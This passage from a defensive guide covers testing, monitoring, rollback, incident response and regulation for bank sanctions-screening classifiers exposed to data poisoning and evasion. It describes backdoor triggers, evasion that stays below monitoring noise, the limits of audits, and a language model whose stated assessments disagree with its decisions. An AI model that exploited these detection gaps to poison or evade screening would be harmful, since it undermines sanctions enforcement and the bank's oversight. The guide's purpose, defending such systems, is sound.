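Suppose a bank tests an old and a new version of its screening classifier on 10,000 trusted cases. Of these, 1,000 should be escalated, including 100 listed people whose Arabic names have Turkish spellings.

| Cases | Number | Old version's errors | New version's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be escalated, Turkish spellings | 100 | 10 | 20 |
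| Should be escalated, all others | 900 | 36 | 22 |
| Should be cleared | 9,000 | 450 | 270 |
| All | 10,000 | 496 | 312 |

Overall, accuracy rises from 95.0% to 96.9% and the miss rate falls from 4.6% to 4.2%. But the miss rate in the Turkish group doubles, from 10% to 20%.

To see whether this could be chance, the bank should look at the individual decisions that changed. Suppose the new version misses 12 people in the group whom the old one caught, and catches 2 whom the old one missed. If the versions were equally good at these names, each change would be equally likely to be a new miss or a new catch, and at least 12 of the 14 would be new misses only about 0.6% of the time. A bank that checks 20 groups will find a result this extreme in at least one of them roughly 12% of the time by chance, so the evidence is a little weaker than the 0.6% suggests. But analysts can examine the 12 new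 misses in about an hour, and the bank should hold the release until they have.

The cause may be poisoned data, or a filter that deleted too many unusual names from the training set. While the team looks for the cause, the bank could raise an alert on these names whenever either version flags them. That would cut the group's misses to eight but add some false alerts.

### Running both versions on the same traffic

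A trusted set contains only the kinds of case that someone thought to include. Bursztein therefore also suggests a "dark launch", in which the new version scores live traffic but its decisions have no effect. Alternatively, he suggests giving the new version a fraction of the traffic. That suits spam filtering better than sanctions screening, because a listed person might be screened only by the untested version.

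Suppose the old and new versions of a classifier score the same 200,000 payments. The old one flags 6,000 and the new one flags 4,800, with 4,300 payments on both lists. The net fall of 1,200 alerts is made up of 1,700 dropped and 500 added.

Reviewing all 1,700 lost alerts would take about 142 hours at five minutes each. If analysts check a random sample of 300 and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the alerts were wrongly lost, which still allows for up to 17. They should also group the lost alerts by customer, payee, analyst, language and any shared phrase. If 40 of them involve one trading company, a random sample would include about seven, and reviewers might not notice the connection, which grouping would reveal immediately. Analysts should review every group, including those where the change appears to be an improvement.

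A dark launch doesn't reveal cases that both versions miss, or a backdoor whose trigger has not yet appeared in the traffic, as with the future timestamp in Kaspersky's experiment.

### Keeping a version to return to

To restore an old version of the classifier, the bank needs the model file as well as the threshold, the text-cleaning tables, any prompts and the software that computes the features. It should practise the restoration and check that the old version reproduces its recorded decisions.

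The watchlist is an exception. A restored classifier must use the current list, or it will raise no alerts on people sanctioned since the backup.

The previous version of a classifier may have been trained on the same poisoned records, so the bank should keep several versions, ideally including one trained only on closely checked data. A hosted language model is harder to restore. Huyut warns that the version a supplier serves can change, and the bank may have no copy of the old one. Rerunning a small part of the trusted set every day would at least show whether decisions had changed without a release.

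### What to watch in service

An attacker who practises on the live system may send many near-identical submissions, such as applications that share a birth date and address but spell the name differently. Software can count these across accounts, though some will come from honest customers who mistyped something. Counting won't reveal an attacker who practises on a surrogate model or guesses correctly the first time.

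Shifts in scores can show that inputs or customers have changed. Bursztein describes a case in which monitoring for a similar kind of shift worked well. When criminals began using Google's cloud computers to mine cryptocurrency, the machines' resource use changed so sharply that an anomaly detector picked it up. A careful attack on a screening filter may be much less visible. Suppose 500 names a month normally score just below the alert threshold. Chance alone will typically move that number by about 22 in either direction, so ten deliberate evasions would not stand out. An attack that lowers scores well below the threshold wouldn't appear in this range. A rise to 700 would deserve attention, but it might only mean that the bank has started advertising in another country.

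Unusual feedback, such as a surge of "not spam" reports or one analyst suddenly clearing far more alerts, may be a sign of poisoning, though correctly labelled poison doesn't produce it. Bursztein reports that attackers have boosted legitimate content to cover their tracks or to get an innocent owner punished, so a platform shouldn't assume that whoever benefits from the feedback is responsible.

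Randomly re-reviewing cleared cases is the most direct check on misses. Huyut argues that reviewers should sample the alerts a model cleared, because the risk is in those alerts. If one cleared alert in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including a wrongly cleared one. Ten samples of that size raise the chance to 95%. But reviewers may repeat the original mistake if they see the same misleading evidence. They shouldn't see the first decision. The bank can also mix in known cases to measure how often reviewers miss them. Cases that never raised an alert need a separate sample, which will usually find very little.

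For language models, software can also compare the model's stated assessment of the name and date with its decision, which takes very little compute. This check would have caught most of qwen3.8-flash-next's misses in Huyut's test, but not those in which the assessment itself was wrong.

### After a suspected attack

As with false labels, the bank can act before it knows whether anyone meant harm.

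1. **Save the evidence.** Copy the logs, model files and training data before anyone changes them.
2. **Limit the damage.** Stop retraining, stop automatic clearing of the affected kind of case, and send those cases to analysts. Bursztein advises having controls ready to delay or halt processing, and knowing whom to call.
3. **Find the cause.** Run the suspect cases through earlier versions.
4. **Restore a working version.** Choose one that handles the suspect cases correctly and passes the trusted-set test.
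5. **Repair and retest.** Correct or quarantine the bad records, retrain, and repeat every release test.
6. **Rescreen past cases.** Go back to the first day on which an affected version was in use.
7. **Report what the law requires.** A bank that finds it has served a listed person generally has to freeze the assets and tell the sanctions authority.

In step 3, poisoning becomes more likely if an older version flags the suspect cases and the current one passes them, although a legitimate change in the training data could have the same effect. If every version passes them, the attacker has probably found an existing gap, or the poisoning predates the oldest version the bank kept.

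Rescreening takes the most work. The bank must include payments that never raised an alert, which is possible only if it kept the original inputs. Suppose the affected version was in use for 90 days and handled 20,000 payments a day. If the repaired version newly flags 0.3% of those 1.8 million payments, analysts have 5,400 alerts to review, which takes 450 hours at five minutes each. They should start with the accounts, analysts or phrases connected to the suspect records. Each confirmed miss then needs a corrected label before the next retraining. If the attack caused false alarms, the bank should also reconsider the people it refused.

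### What the EU's AI Act requires

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act covers poisoning and evasion, but only in systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that target training data or pretrained components, or that use inputs designed to cause mistakes. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, a risk that a bank faces when it trains on its own dispositions.

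Article 15 sets no maximum miss rate or attack success rate. It requires a system's instructions to declare its accuracy, but in the earlier example a single accuracy figure improved while misses in one group doubled. The article also refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system, so it is unclear whether it covers a corrupt analyst whose job is to assign labels. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and in how they relate to machine-learning research.

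In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the duties for the stand-alone high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. A system already in use by the new date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It isn't obvious whether routine retraining on new data counts as a change in design.

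### Is bank screening high-risk?

A compliance-screening classifier is probably not high-risk under Annex III of the EU AI Act in most cases. The annex's heading on access to essential private services covers only the uses listed under it, even though a false sanctions match can cause someone to lose a bank account. The listed use closest to banking is the assessment of people's creditworthiness, which excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set out.

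Anti-money-laundering systems don't ordinarily fall within Annex III either, according to Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*, a commentary on the draft guidelines, unless their purpose is linked to credit scoring and the bank also intends to use them for it. A bank that feeds its laundering scores into loan decisions could therefore bring the classifier under Article 15. Sanctions screening should also fall outside Annex III, since comparing a name with a list doesn't assess anyone's credit.

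Financial intelligence units are the public bodies that receive banks' reports of suspicious activity. Under recital 59 of the Act, systems they use for administrative analysis under anti-money-laundering law don't count as high-risk law-enforcement systems. A bank isn't such a unit, so it can't rely on that recital for its own screening.

The fraud exception doesn't extend to public benefits. The Commission's draft treats a system that flags benefit claims for a fraud investigation as high-risk, even when a person takes over every flagged case. The guidelines are not binding, and a companion draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

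### Meaningful human intervention

The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will also apply to banks from 10 July 2027, whether or not their classifiers are high-risk. Article 76(5) allows automated customer checks only under certain conditions. As Huyut summarises it, a decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or to increase or reduce the checks on them, must be "subject to meaningful human intervention". The customer must also be able to get an explanation and challenge the decision, which may limit how much a bank can withhold about its reasons.

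It is unclear whether clearing a level-1 alert is such a decision. Huyut points out that if it is, a model that sends fewer alerts to people also reduces human intervention in the cases it clears. On a strict reading, a person might have to consider every clearance that leads to a new account, which would remove much of the saving. On a looser reading, it might be enough if the employee who approves the account sees the alert and has the power to reverse the model's decision. A random review weeks later helps find misses, but it seems a weak basis for saying that a person intervened in the cases it didn't sample.

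Until courts or supervisors settle the question, a bank should record what the employee saw, how long the decision took and how often employees overruled the model. Someone who approves thousands of clearances at four seconds each is unlikely to be intervening meaningfully.

### The ETSI standard

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, is more specific about procedure than Article 15. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

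| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Audit trail for models, datasets and prompts; origin of public training data | Log of changes to prompts and settings |
| Testing | Security assessment before release; new tests of models that others released | Independent security testers; full retest after a major update |
| Monitoring | Logs of system and user actions | Analysis of logs for drift and poisoning |
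| Recovery | Tested plans for incidents and recovery | Ability to restore a known good state |

The standard also requires organisations to repeat their data checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. This would cover many systems that retrain on dispositions. But the standard only recommends two of the most useful protections against poisoning, analysing the logs and being able to restore a good version, so a bank could meet every requirement without ever searching its logs for signs of poisoned data. The standard also sets no limit on misses.

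Meeting it doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act, which presumes compliance only for systems that follow its own "harmonised" standards. By 21 October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of these for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by the European Parliament's research service. Regulation 2026/1744 adds another route for some products. A high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

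### US guidance

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk that asked banks for independent validation, continuing monitoring and "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who have the standing to force changes. A team that follows the guidance would compare model versions and question a sudden improvement, even though the guidance wasn't specifically about attackers.

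OFAC's 2019 framework for sanctions compliance calls for testing and audit, and lists faulty screening software as a cause of past violations. Some of that software ignored alternative spellings or used an out-of-date list. In 2025, US security agencies and foreign partners published advice on AI data security that covers poisoned data, drift and the data supply chain. It recommends tracking where data came from and using digital signatures to detect changes. A signature can show that nobody altered a record after signing, but not whether the record was already poisoned.

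None of these documents sets an acceptable attack success rate. Agencies revise and withdraw guidance, so a bank should confirm with its supervisor which version applies, particularly for the 2011 document.

### What an auditor can ask for

An auditor should choose the samples, since a bank that selects its own examples will naturally pick tidy ones.

| Evidence | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|
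| Release limits, with dates, and results for each group | Someone changed a limit after the test, or an average hides a failing group |
| Decisions that changed between versions | Nobody reviewed the lost alerts |
| Origin of randomly chosen training labels | The bank can't tell who or what assigned a label |
| Logged decisions that the auditor runs again | The same version and input give an unexplained different result |
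| A restoration exercise | No earlier version works, or it uses an old watchlist |
| Re-reviews of cleared cases | There is no random sample, or reviewers often miss the known cases |
| Records of past incidents | The bank never rescreened the affected cases |

The auditor should also submit test names that the bank has never seen, including spellings from genuine documents. If one passes without an alert, complete paperwork does not excuse the miss. One missed spelling variant may fall within the bank's agreed limit, but missing an exact name is a failure.

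A passed audit gives limited assurance about poisoning, because it checks only a sample of labels and a label with a proper source can still be false. If an auditor traces 60 random training labels and finds a proper source for each, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all labels lack one. In a set of 50,000, up to roughly 2,500 labels could still be untraceable, and a few dozen poisoned records may be enough for a backdoor.

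The audit also covers only the versions and attacks that the auditor examined. It can't rule out a trigger that nobody tried, and the next retraining may introduce a new fault. If the bank builds on a supplier's pretrained model, the auditor may have no access to its training data. The audit report should then list the model as an untested dependency, so that readers don't take the bank's clean records as evidence about the supplier's data.
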